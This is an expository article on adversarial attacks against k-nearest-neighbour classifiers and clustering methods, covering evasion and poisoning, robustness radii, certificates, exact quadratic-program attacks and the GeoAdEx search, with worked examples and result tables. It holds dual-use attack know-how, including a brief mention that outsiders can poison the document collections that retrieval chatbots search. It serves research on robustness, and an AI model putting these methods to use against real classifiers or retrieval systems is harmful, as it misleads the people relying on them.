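# Adversarial attacks on k-nearest-neighbour classifiers and clustering methods

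## Nearest neighbours, clusters and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate change to its input, or to the data behind it, that makes its output wrong. Most research on these attacks concerns neural networks, but older, simpler methods that rely on distances between data points are also vulnerable. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) gives a new item the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled items into groups whose members lie close together. Similarity search returns the stored items nearest to a query. An attacker who can move or add a point changes which points are near each other, which can change the output of all these methods.

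### Distance and the nearest-neighbour rule

These methods represent each item as a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. A program file might be represented by counts of its various network requests. A distance assigns a number to every pair of points. In *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011), Murtagh and Contreras give three conditions it must meet. The distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a. It must be zero if a and b coincide and positive otherwise. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

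Many common distances are calculated by taking the difference in each coordinate, raising its size to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the Manhattan distance, and p = 2 gives the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. As p grows without limit, only the largest difference counts, which gives the maximum distance. An attacker's change to an item is called a perturbation, and its size, or norm, is one of these distances measured between the original item and the changed one. The norm is written l2 for the Euclidean distance and l-infinity for the maximum distance.

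The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. Brightening every pixel of the 28-by-28 image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a perturbation with an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of 2.8. Changing one pixel from black to white produces a perturbation with a norm of 1 under both measures. The uniform brightening is therefore the larger change under l2 but much the smaller under l-infinity. Text retrieval often uses cosine similarity instead, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. A smaller angle between query and document means a better match.

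Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the k-NN rule in 1951. Training only involves storing labelled examples. To classify a new item, the classifier computes its distance to every stored example, finds the k closest, and returns their most common label. With two classes, an odd k avoids ties.

For k = 1, the rule divides the space into regions called Voronoi cells, after the mathematician Georgy Voronoy. Each cell contains the places closer to its own stored point than to any other. Suppose there are three stored points on a plane: a red one at (0, 0), a blue one at (4, 0) and a second red one at (0, 6). A vertical boundary lies halfway between the lower red point and the blue one, and a horizontal boundary lies halfway between the two red points. They meet at (2, 3). From there, a third boundary, midway between the blue point and the upper red one, runs up and to the right, completing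 the division into three cells.

A query gets the label of the point whose cell it falls in. A query at (1, 1) lies in the lower red cell, one unit from the blue cell. Crossing the wall between the two red cells changes a query's nearest neighbour but not its label. In higher dimensions the walls are hyperplanes, and the cells remain convex under the Euclidean distance. For larger k, the cells are replaced by order-k cells, whose points share the same k nearest neighbours. With k = 3, all three points on the sheet vote on every query, so every query is labelled red.

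### Three ways to cluster

Clustering starts without labels. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, describe a clustering algorithm as a function that maps a whole data set to a grouping of its items. This definition is very general, but it shows that an item's group can depend on all the other items, which matters for security.

Linkage methods start with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly join the two closest clusters until one cluster holds everything. Merges are never undone, and their sequence forms a tree called a dendrogram. Versions differ in how they measure the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members between the clusters, and complete linkage uses the most distant pair. For six items on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, the two triples are 4 apart by single linkage and 8 apart by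 complete linkage. The user gets clusters by cutting the tree at a chosen distance, and a good distance is often hard to find. In this example, cutting at a distance of 3 leaves the two triples as separate clusters.

Density-based clustering treats a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. Ester, Kriegel and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, DBSCAN, in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (1996). The user sets a radius and a minimum number of points. An item with at least that many points within the radius, itself included, is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, and they can form chains of any length, so clusters can take any shape. An item that is not a core point but lies within the radius of one is a border point and joins its cluster. All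 other items are noise and belong to no cluster. Two dense groups stay apart only if the gap between them exceeds the radius. A border point within reach of two clusters goes to whichever the algorithm finds first, a small ambiguity that Schubert, Sander and colleagues (2017), in *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited*, consider rare and of little interest.

In k-means clustering, the user chooses the number of clusters, k, which is unrelated to the k in k-NN. The method tries to place k centres so that the average squared distance from each item to its centre is small. The usual procedure starts from provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until no item changes cluster. It always stops, but not always at the best grouping, and different starting centres can lead to different results. Arthur and Vassilvitskii,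 in *k-means++*, attribute the method's appeal to its speed and simplicity and note that it does not guarantee accuracy. The assignment step is the one-nearest-neighbour rule with the centres as the stored points, so each cluster sits inside a Voronoi cell. Ester and colleagues objected that the resulting convex shapes were very restrictive.

### What the attacker controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. In evasion, the system is fixed and the attacker changes an input at the time of use so that the system misjudges it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. On the sheet of paper, evasion means moving the query from (1, 1) across the vertical wall. In poisoning, the attacker adds, changes or removes points in the data the system uses.

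Poisoned data affect a neural network only when someone trains it on them, which changes its weights. A k-NN classifier doesn't need this step, because the stored data are the model. If an attacker adds a blue point at (1, 1.5) to the sheet, the classifier immediately labels the query at (1, 1) blue, since its nearest neighbour is now half a unit away. The new point has its own cell in what was red territory. Clustering does have to run again before a new point has any effect, but it runs directly on the data. If an attacker adds an item at 4 to the line of six, the gaps on either side of it are 2, below the cut at 3, so the next run of single linkage returns one cluster instead of two.

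The distinction between evasion and poisoning is less clear for clustering than for classification. Biggio and colleagues point out that clustering has no test phase in which a finished system classifies new items, so an attacker can change the result only by changing the data. A malware writer who disguises a sample so that it lands in an unrelated group has altered one item, as in evasion, but has also altered the data set, as in poisoning. They call this obfuscation and reserve the word poisoning for attempts to spoil the grouping as a whole, a narrower use than NIST's.

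A targeted attacker wants the system to misjudge one or a few particular items, for example by putting a file in the wrong family or answering a query wrongly. This attacker usually has reason to leave everything else alone, because a visibly broken system attracts attention. An indiscriminate attacker wants to make the output useless for everyone. The two may need quite different numbers of points, and a defence that limits the average damage can still leave a single chosen item exposed.

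Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, which for k-NN includes the stored examples themselves. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs, or build a stand-in model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the real system. Other attackers have partial knowledge. Biggio and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the data, of the features computed from each item, of the algorithm and of its parameters, and they note that an attacker without the real data can often collect a similar sample from the same source. Few real attackers know everything, but researchers study the white-box case because, as NIST explains, it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

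Even a fully informed attacker works within a budget, usually a maximum perturbation norm for evasion and a maximum number of points for poisoning. There may also be practical limits, since modified malware must still run. NIST describes attempts to adapt image attacks to network traffic and program files. These produced infeasible examples because the features of a real file depend on one another and cannot take arbitrary values. The attacker therefore has to find a suitable point in the feature space and also produce an actual file with those features.

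These questions matter in practice because security tools often gather data from the people they are meant to guard against. Analysts collect malware with honeypots, machines that deliberately expose known weaknesses to attract infections, and anyone can send a file to one. The analysts then cluster the samples to find related ones, and some systems automatically generate detection signatures from the clusters. Intrusion detectors have a similar problem when they learn what normal network traffic looks like from traffic that outsiders partly produce. NIST lists demonstrated poisoning attacks against both malware clustering and traffic anomaly detection. A third use is retrieval, where many search tools, and many chatbots that look up documents before they answer, compare embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes so that similar items lie close together. If outsiders can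 contribute documents to the collection, they can add points to the data that these systems search.

### Measuring robustness

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius of a classifier at an input as the shortest distance from that input to another that receives a different label. For the query at (1, 1) on the original sheet, with k = 1, the radius is 1, the distance to the vertical decision boundary. The radius does not depend on whether the original label is correct, so a classifier that labels every input red is perfectly robust even though it is mostly useless. For this reason, they also define astuteness, a measure that counts only inputs that are both robust and correctly classified.

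In realistic cases researchers cannot read the radius off a drawing, so they bound it from above and below, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because if a perturbation of some size changes the label, the radius can be no larger than that size. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the label, so it gives a lower bound. When the attack and the certificate are both the best possible, the two bounds both equal the radius.

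The sheet of paper example shows how an attack and a certificate bound the radius. An attacker who pushes the query from (1, 1) directly towards the blue point crosses the decision boundary after about 1.05 units, so the radius is at most 1.05. The query starts 1.41 units from the nearest red point and 3.16 from the only blue one. By the triangle inequality, a move of length r can increase the first distance by at most r and reduce the second by at most r, so the blue point cannot become nearest unless 2r is at least 1.75, the difference between the two distances. This certifies that no attack smaller than 0.87 can succeed. The true radius, 1, lies between the two bounds. Poisoning can be bounded in the same way, with the attack's size measured in points. An attack that succeeds by adding five points shows that five are enough. A certificate for five would prove that no attack adding five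 points can succeed.

A failed attack gives neither bound, because it shows only that the perturbations someone tried did not work. From (1, 1), moves of 1.5 units up, down or to the left all leave the answer red, so a tester who tried only those might wrongly conclude that the radius exceeds 1.5. In 784 dimensions, a tester can miss vastly more directions. This mistake is common. NIST describes a history of published defences that held up against relatively weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

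This mistake is especially easy to make with distance-based methods, because the standard tool for attacking neural networks does not work on them directly. A neural network's scores vary smoothly with the input, so an attacker can use the gradient of a score, its slope in each coordinate, to find the small change that helps most. The output of k-NN is a step function, constant within each cell and jumping at certain walls, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Moving the query at (1, 1) by a hundredth of a unit in any direction leaves the answer red and gives no hint that blue lies to the right. An attack that follows gradients can therefore stall even when a successful perturbation is close by.

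Clustering is no easier to attack, because a small shift of one item usually leaves the grouping unchanged until a merge or assignment flips and many items change cluster together. The attacker generally has to rerun the algorithm to find out whether this has happened. The underlying distances do vary smoothly, however, so many attackers have replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier's hard vote with a smooth surrogate that has gradients, then checked whether the resulting perturbation also fools the real classifier. Others have used rules of thumb, such as moving towards the nearest example of another class. Wang, Liu and colleagues objected that neither approach is sure to find the smallest perturbation, and worked instead with the cell boundaries, whose positions are determined exactly by the stored points.

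## The smallest change that fools a one-nearest-neighbour digit classifier

In 2019, Wang and colleagues showed how to compute the exact robustness radius of a 1-NN classifier and a perturbation that attains it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues independently reached the same result in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2020). The main test case was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels.

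### Why the straight line is not the shortest route

One way to attack 1-NN is to pick a training point of another class and move the input straight towards it until the label changes. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed trying this with every training point of another class and keeping the shortest successful move. A small example shows that the result is not always optimal for k = 1, although they said it was.

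In a two-dimensional example, the input is at (0, 0), two training points of its class are at (3, 0) and (0, 2), and one training point of another class is at (3, 1). The input's nearest neighbour is (0, 2), so the classifier labels it correctly. As the input moves straight towards (3, 1), it becomes closer to (3, 1) than to (0, 2), but it stays closer to (3, 0) until it reaches the halfway point, (1.5, 0.5). The straight-line attack therefore needs a perturbation of norm 1.581. A shorter perturbation, of norm 1.269, moves the input to (7/6, 1/2), where all three training points are equally far away. From there, the slightest step into the region where (3, 1) is the nearest training point changes the label.

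The straight line fails to give the smallest change because the attacker only has to reach the other point's Voronoi cell, and the nearest part of that cell may lie in quite a different direction from the point itself. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. For example, remove the point at (0, 2) and move the other two to (30, 0) and (30, 1). The boundary between their cells is then a horizontal line at height 0.5, so moving half a unit upwards is enough, while the straight-line attack needs about 15 units.

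### One quadratic program per training point

For each training point of another class, the exact method finds the shortest move that brings the input at least as close to that point as to every training point of the input's own class. The shortest of these moves is the smallest perturbation. The method needs no constraint for points of a third class, because the label is still wrong if one of them is nearer.

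Write z for the input, d for the move, t for the other-class point under consideration and s for any same-class point. The problem for t is to minimise ½|d|² subject to

|z + d − t|² ≤ |z + d − s|² for every s.

Both sides contain |d|², which cancels. What remains is

d · (t − s) ≥ g, where g = (|z − t|² − |z − s|²) / 2.

The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Each constraint is linear in d and keeps the end of the move on s's side of the plane midway between s and t. In the example, the point (3, 0) requires the second coordinate of d to be at least 1/2. The point (0, 2) requires three times the first coordinate, minus the second, to be at least 3. The shortest move that meets the second requirement alone is (0.9, −0.3), which violates the first. The shortest move that meets both is (7/6, 1/2), with equality in each.

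Minimising a squared length under linear constraints is a convex quadratic program. It has no false minima where a search could get stuck, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). There is one program per other-class point, so the whole problem also takes polynomial time. Each program finds the nearest spot in a cell without drawing the Voronoi diagram or listing the cell's corners. Drawing the diagram would be impractical for images, because the time grows roughly as the number of training points raised to half the number of dimensions, which for MNIST is the 392nd power.

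For some other classifiers the same problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied neural networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. They proved that deciding whether such a network has an input and output that satisfy given linear constraints is NP-complete. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved a similar result for classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Both proofs encode a logic puzzle whose clauses must all hold. In the tree version, each clause becomes a tree that contributes 1 if the clause holds and a large negative number if it fails, so the total is positive only for a solution of the puzzle. Finding any input with a positive total is therefore hard, however large a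 change is allowed. With 1-NN, finding an input with the wrong label is trivial, because any stored point of another class is one.

Although the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, Kantchelian and colleagues could compute optimal attacks on common tree models in acceptable time. The problem remains hard in practice for neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes complete verification as a major computational bottleneck for further progress on certifiably robust networks.

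How hard the exact radius is to compute also depends on the distance 1-NN uses. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) studied a close relative of 1-NN that replaces the training images with a smaller set of learned points, called prototypes. When the classifier uses the Euclidean distance, the exact radius can be computed in polynomial time whether the attacker's budget is measured in the Manhattan, Euclidean or maximum norm. With the maximum distance, all three cases are NP-hard, and with the Manhattan distance, only the maximum-norm budget is tractable. The |d|² terms cancel only with the Euclidean distance, and without that cancellation the constraints are no longer linear.

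### Lower bounds from the dual problem

Solving a program gives an attack. A certificate needs a lower bound, which comes from adding the constraints together. Give every same-class point s a weight of zero or more. Any move d that satisfies all the constraints also satisfies their weighted sum, d · v ≥ G, where v is the weighted sum of the differences t − s and G is the weighted sum of the values g. For any two vectors, ½|d|² is at least d · v − ½|v|², because the two differ by ½|d − v|², which cannot be negative. Together these give

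½|d|² ≥ G − ½|v|².

The right-hand side does not contain d, so for any choice of weights, no move into the cell of t can be shorter than the square root of 2G − |v|². The dual problem is to choose the weights that make this bound as large as possible. Wang and colleagues show that, provided t does not coincide with a same-class point, the largest bound equals the length of the shortest move, and v is that move. In the example, the best weights are 8/9 for (3, 0) and 7/18 for (0, 2). They give v = (7/6, 1/2) and a bound of 1.269, which equals the length of the shortest move.

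A quick certificate comes from using only one non-zero weight. The best value for it has a simple formula, and the bound becomes

(|z − t|² − |z − s|²) / (2|t − s|),

or zero if this is negative. Geometrically, this is the distance from the input to the plane midway between s and t. To enter the cell of t, the input must get past every such plane that separates it from t, so for each t the farthest plane counts. The attacker can choose any t, so the certificate for the input is the smallest of these values over all t. In the example the two planes are 0.5 and 0.949 away, which certifies a radius of 0.949. The true radius is larger because the nearest spot on the farther plane lies on the wrong side of the other one.

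This bound is never worse than the triangle-inequality certificate, which is half the difference between the input's distances to t and to the input's nearest same-class point. The numerator above equals that difference times the sum of the two distances, and the sum is at least |t − s|. In the example, the triangle inequality certifies only 0.581. For the three points on the sheet of paper in the previous section, it certified 0.87, while the new formula gives the true radius, 1. The gain can be much greater on images. Voráček and Hein found that one of their prototype classifiers on MNIST had a mean certified radius of 0.39 with the triangle inequality and 1.86 with the planes. The exact mean was 1.99 when they also required pixel values to stay between 0 and 1.

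### From 54,000 programs to two or three

An MNIST digit has about 54,000 training images of other classes, and each requires a program with thousands of constraints. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one program with 6,000 constraints. At that rate, solving all the programs for a single digit would take more than 12 days.

Wang and colleagues avoid most of this work by sorting the other-class images by distance from the input and starting with the closest, which is the most likely to give a short perturbation. Solving the first program gives a successful attack of known length. They then skip the program for any image whose plane-distance bound exceeds that length, because it cannot yield a shorter attack. Suppose the example had a second other-class point at (−4, −1). The plane between it and (0, 2) is 1.3 units from the input, which is more than 1.269, so one short calculation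 rules the point out.

On average, 2.53 programs per digit were left to solve. Without the sorting, the average rose to 25.49 and the time per digit from 8.3 to 36.7 seconds. The screening needed to check each candidate against only eight same-class images.

A second screening rule shrinks the programs by removing constraints that cannot affect the answer. A plane's constraint can be removed if the input already lies on the correct side of the plane and its distance from the plane is greater than the length of the shortest move. The solver then works on the dual problem, starting with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusting the one that looks most promising. In the example, the bound rises from 0.949 after the first step to 1.241 and 1.266 after the next two, approaching 1.269. On a tenth of the MNIST training set, this procedure was more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers.

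The method is fast because few weights are non-zero at the optimum. In a sample of 100 programs on MNIST, the average was about 50 out of some 7,600. A non-zero weight means that the move ends exactly on the corresponding plane, so the best move into a cell typically ends where dozens of planes meet. A straight line towards a training image is unlikely to enter the cell at that point.

### Attacks and certificates on digits and clothing

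The exact radius can be used to measure the other methods' error. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 correctly classified test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Perturbation sizes are mean l2 norms, and every attack succeeded on every image.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Time for 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from plane distances | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 s |
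| Exact smallest perturbation | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 s |
| Programs for the ten nearest other-class images | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 s |
| Program for the nearest one | 1.530 | 1.142 | 44 s |
| Attack on a smooth surrogate | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 s |
| Straight line, best of ten | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 s |
| Straight line, one attempt | 1.851 | 1.446 | 145 s |
| Straight line towards a class mean | 4.561 | 4.179 | 41 s |

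An l2 norm of 1.491, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, would change each one by only about 5% of the range from black to white. Relying on one straight-line attempt would overestimate the mean radius by 24% on digits and 28% on clothing. Sitawarin and Wagner proposed a simple baseline attack that moves towards the average image of another class, and it overestimates the mean radius roughly threefold on digits. The certificate underestimates the radius, which is the safe direction, by 8% on digits and 5% on clothing.

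The surrogate attack came within 8% of the optimum on digits, but gradient attacks do not always come so close. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, credited Yang and colleagues with the exact solution for k = 1 and compared their own attacks with it. On a classifier that told 3s from 5s, with 1,000 training images of each, the exact minimum change averaged 2.475. The changes found by their 2019 gradient attack averaged 3.434, and those found by an improved version averaged 2.748. The exact computation took about 30 hours, and Yang and colleagues' quicker approximation gave the same mean in two hours. The improved gradient attack took five minutes. For larger k, the number of cells makes exact computation impractical, and gradient attacks become more useful.

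### Comparison with neural networks

The same approach works for attackers who may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, called an l-infinity budget. The constraints stay the same, but the quantity to minimise becomes the largest change to any pixel, so each quadratic program becomes a linear one. Wang and colleagues used this to compare 1-NN with an ordinary convolutional neural network at a budget of 0.1.

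| Data | Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack | Error that certification cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| MNIST | Network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |

The last two columns agree for 1-NN because the computation is exact, but they differ widely for the network. On MNIST, the attack on the network failed for about 18% of the digits, but the verification method could not prove any digit safe. Under attack, 1-NN has a large advantage over the network on digits and a slight one on clothing, where it also makes far more mistakes even without an attack. The researchers did not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they warned that its ordinary error is too high on more complex images, such as the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

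Their network was also easy to beat because it was not trained to be robust. Voráček and Hein later compared 1-NN with networks trained so that a verifier can certify them. At the same budget of 0.1 on MNIST, they certified 78.3% of digits for 1-NN, somewhat more than the 2019 figure, partly because they ruled out perturbations that push a pixel below black or above white. One network trained for robustness in several norms reached 87.6%. Another, trained by a method called CROWN-IBP, had a certified accuracy of 93.0% even at a budget of 0.3. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) certified up to 88.33% of 300 digits at 0.2 for networks trained in this way. 1-NN is therefore more robust to l-infinity attacks than an undefended network, but clearly less robust than one trained to resist them.

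The robustness of 1-NN is closer to that of neural networks in the Euclidean norm. At a small budget of 0.3, 1-NN still classified 93.6% of MNIST digits correctly, more than the 89.6% that Voráček and Hein list for the network trained in several norms. Newer networks have since surpassed 1-NN at this budget, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a best result of 95.7%. At a budget of 1.58, 1-NN classified 47.3% correctly, while the best of five certified networks in the 2022 comparison reached 62.8%.

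Choosing the stored points for robustness makes the classifier considerably more robust. Voráček and Hein trained 4,000 prototypes to maximise the plane-distance certificate and kept 73.0% of digits correct at 1.58, better than all five networks. The distance itself can also be trained. In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the certificate to Mahalanobis distances, which stretch the space by a learned matrix before measuring. They found that matrices trained only for accuracy could leave the classifier less robust than the plain Euclidean distance. Compared with earlier learned distances, training the matrix to enlarge the certified radius reduced errors under attack without lowering ordinary accuracy. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) learns a local distance function. Its certificate is a margin test like the triangle-inequality bound,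 with an added factor for how fast the learned distances can change as the input moves.

On harder images, such as CIFAR-10 photographs, a prototype classifier that compared images pixel by pixel was right only 48.6% of the time. Voráček and Hein raised this to 80.3% by measuring distances between the outputs of a neural network's layers, and certified 40.5% of the images against perturbations measured by the same distance. But the improved classifier's accuracy still fell to 23% when an attacker could change each pixel value by 2 steps out of 255, and to zero at 8 steps.

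*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) revives the broader idea that distance-based classifiers are naturally robust. The tested models score an input by adding up its similarity to every training point, with a learned weight for each point. Similarity falls off smoothly with distance, so these models resemble a nearest-neighbour vote in which every point takes part. On Fashion-MNIST and two sets of handwritten characters, they were generally more robust than networks with ordinary training, and sometimes matched or beat networks trained on adversarial examples. On Japanese characters at an l-infinity budget of 40/255, one kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy, against 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Two other kernel machines with the same similarity function kept only 12.5% and 16.2%, so robustness depends heavily on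 how the weights are trained. The most robust type was also among the least accurate on unaltered images.

Yadav and colleagues did not include 1-NN, and they measured robustness only by attacking the models, so their accuracies are upper limits on robust accuracy. They acknowledge that their main attacks were tuned for neural networks and might make kernel machines look more robust than they are. They consider this unlikely because the models are smooth and a gradient-free attack gave mostly similar results. They could not run an exact check like the one for 1-NN, because a kernel machine's boundaries are curved and cannot be written as a set of linear constraints.

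## Attacking a vote among several neighbours

To fool a 1-NN classifier, an attacker only has to make a point of another class the nearest neighbour. With k = 3 and two classes, at least two of the three nearest neighbours must have the wrong label. The attacker can choose which two, and this makes the smallest perturbation much harder to find.

### Cells that share the same neighbours

Suppose seven training points lie on a line, with red ones at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 and blue ones at 4 and 8. An input at 2 has 0, 3 and 4 as its three nearest neighbours, so the classifier labels it red by two votes to one. As the input moves right past 3, the point at 6 replaces the one at 0, and red still wins. At 5.5, the point at 8 replaces the one at 3. The neighbours are now 4, 6 and 8, and blue wins. At 6.5, the point at 9 replaces the one at 4, and red wins again. Blue therefore wins only between 5.5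 and 6.5, so the robustness radius at 2 is the distance to 5.5, which is 3.5.

Each of these stretches is an order-3 Voronoi cell, within which the three nearest neighbours stay the same. Each wall of an order-k cell lies on a plane midway between one of the cell's k neighbours and one of the other training points. With n training points, there are k(n − k) such pairs, so a cell has at most that many walls. Crossing a wall replaces one of the k neighbours, but the predicted label changes only if the replacement changes which label wins the vote.

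The number of possible cells is "n choose k", the number of ways to pick k points out of n. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, there are up to 166,167,000 cells with up to 2,991 planes each. Many sets of k points have no cell. On a line, the three nearest points are always consecutive, so 1,000 points produce only 998 order-3 cells. Spaces with more dimensions can have far more cells.

The exact method for 1-NN extends to larger k by solving one program per cell instead of one per training point. Yang and colleagues proved that searching every cell with a different label finds the smallest perturbation. This takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the number of cells grows roughly as n to the power k, where n is the number of training points. With 1,000 training points and one millisecond per cell, attacking one input could take 46 hours for k = 3 and about 260 years for k = 5.

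### Searching a few likely cells

Yang and colleagues therefore also proposed an approximate region-based attack, which solves the programs only for the cells containing the nearest training points whose labels differ from the input's. They tested it against 3-NN on nine two-class data sets, searching 50 cells per input and measuring perturbations in the l-infinity norm. On all nine, the attack found smaller perturbations on average than three earlier attacks. On handwritten 1s and 7s, reduced to 25 features, its mean perturbation was 0.097, compared with 0.221 for the next best attack.

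The seven points on the line show how this shortcut can fail. The blue points at 4 and 8 both lie in cells where red wins, and the only cell where blue wins contains no blue point, so the approximate attack would search the wrong cells and find no adversarial example. Yang and colleagues argue that every cell they search gives a valid adversarial example because it contains a training point with another label, but this is guaranteed only for k = 1. Extra computing time also has limited benefit, because the attack can never search more cells than there are training points with other labels.

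For k = 3 and two classes, Wang and colleagues first pick two points of the other class, enough to win the vote, and one same-class point that may remain a neighbour. A quadratic program then finds the shortest move that brings the input closer to both other-class points than to every other same-class point. On the line, choosing 4 and 8 and allowing 6 to remain gives the correct answer, a move to 5.5.

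There are too many such triples to try them all, so Wang and colleagues use a greedy version. It picks a group of other-class points and first solves the program without allowing any same-class point to remain. It then drops the constraints for a few same-class points that limited the move and solves the program again. This version also fails on the line, where the first program has no solution because no place is closer to both 4 and 8 than to 6. It succeeded on every digit in their experiments, where the space has 784 dimensions and such conflicts are easier to avoid.

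Gradient attacks on a smooth surrogate do not need to search the cells. Sitawarin and Wagner compared their gradient attack with the approximate region-based attack on classifiers that tell 3s from 5s. The gradient attack's mean perturbation was smaller, at 2.967 against 2.986 for k = 3 and 3.091 against 3.247 for k = 5, so the region-based search was missing shorter perturbations. The gradient attack took about five minutes for each k, while the region-based attack took 11 hours for k = 3 and 44 hours for k = 5.

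### Searching outwards from the input

Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2021), introduced GeoAdEx, an algorithm that explores cells in order of distance. It keeps a priority queue, a list from which it can always take the nearest wall next. The search runs as follows:

1. Find the cell that contains the input, and put its walls in the queue with their distances from the input.
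2. Take the nearest wall out of the queue and look at the cell behind it.
3. If that cell has a different label, stop. The nearest spot on the wall gives the smallest perturbation.
4. If the cell has the same label and is new, add its walls to the queue. Then return to step 2.

For the input at 2 on the line, the queue starts with the wall at 3, which is 1 unit away. The cell behind it is red, and its other wall, at 5.5, is 3.5 units away. Behind that wall blue wins the vote, so the search stops with the correct radius after checking three of the five cells.

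The first wall the search removes that leads to a different label is always the nearest such wall. A straight line from the input to the nearest place where the label changes passes only through cells with the original label, and every wall it crosses on the way is closer to the input than the end of the line is. The search therefore removes those walls first and follows the line from cell to cell until it reaches the end. Sitawarin and colleagues used this argument to prove that GeoAdEx finds the optimal perturbation if it has unlimited time.

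The search removes walls from the queue in order of distance, so even if it stops early, the distance to the last wall removed is a certified lower bound on the radius. In the example on the line, stopping after the first wall would have certified a radius of 1. Any adversarial example found so far gives an upper bound. Wang and colleagues had already obtained both bounds by pairing their attack with a separate certificate, although Sitawarin and colleagues write that no earlier approach guaranteed both.

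Finding the walls of each new cell takes the most computation. For each of the k(n − k) candidate planes, the algorithm solves a quadratic program for the nearest spot that lies both on the plane and in the cell. If there is no such spot, the plane is not a wall. Sitawarin and colleagues shortened the list of candidates by proving that when a new point becomes a neighbour, its ordinary 1-NN cell must touch the 1-NN cell of at least one of the k current neighbours. On the line, for example, the 1-NN cell of 6 touches that of 4, which is already a neighbour when 6 enters the vote. The algorithm can therefore ignore any training point whose 1-NN cell touches none of the current neighbours' 1-NN cells.

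Even finding out which 1-NN cells touch takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. The approximate version of GeoAdEx replaces this test with a heuristic that considers only the m training points closest to each current neighbour. In the main experiments m was 20, so a cell had at most 180 candidate planes for k = 3, whatever the number of training points.

With this guess, GeoAdEx loses both guarantees. If a true neighbour is not among the m closest points, the algorithm omits the wall that neighbour creates. The nearest cell with a different label may lie behind that wall, so the perturbation returned may not be the smallest. For the same reason, the distance to the last wall removed is no longer a lower bound. Leaving out planes also makes the computed cells larger than the true ones, so the computed distances can be too short. Sitawarin and colleagues correct this last error by using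 all the planes whenever a wall leads to a different label. The perturbation returned is then a real adversarial example and gives a valid upper bound.

### GeoAdEx against three other attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues tested the approximate version of GeoAdEx on seven data sets with 490 to 15,000 training points. On each, they attacked 100 test points and repeated the experiment ten times. They compared it with the approximate region-based attack, the greedy quadratic programs and the gradient attack. The gradient attack was the best of these three in all 21 comparisons. The table gives GeoAdEx's mean l2 perturbation as a percentage of the gradient attack's, so a figure below 100% means that GeoAdEx's mean perturbation was smaller.

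| Data set | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 86.0% | 97.1% | 100.5% |
| Covtype | 75.0% | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| Diabetes | 74.5% | 84.0% | 95.5% |
| Fourclass | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian | 96.4% | 86.6% | 90.8% |
| Letters | 96.7% | 99.7% | 102.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 97.1% | 99.0% | 101.8% |

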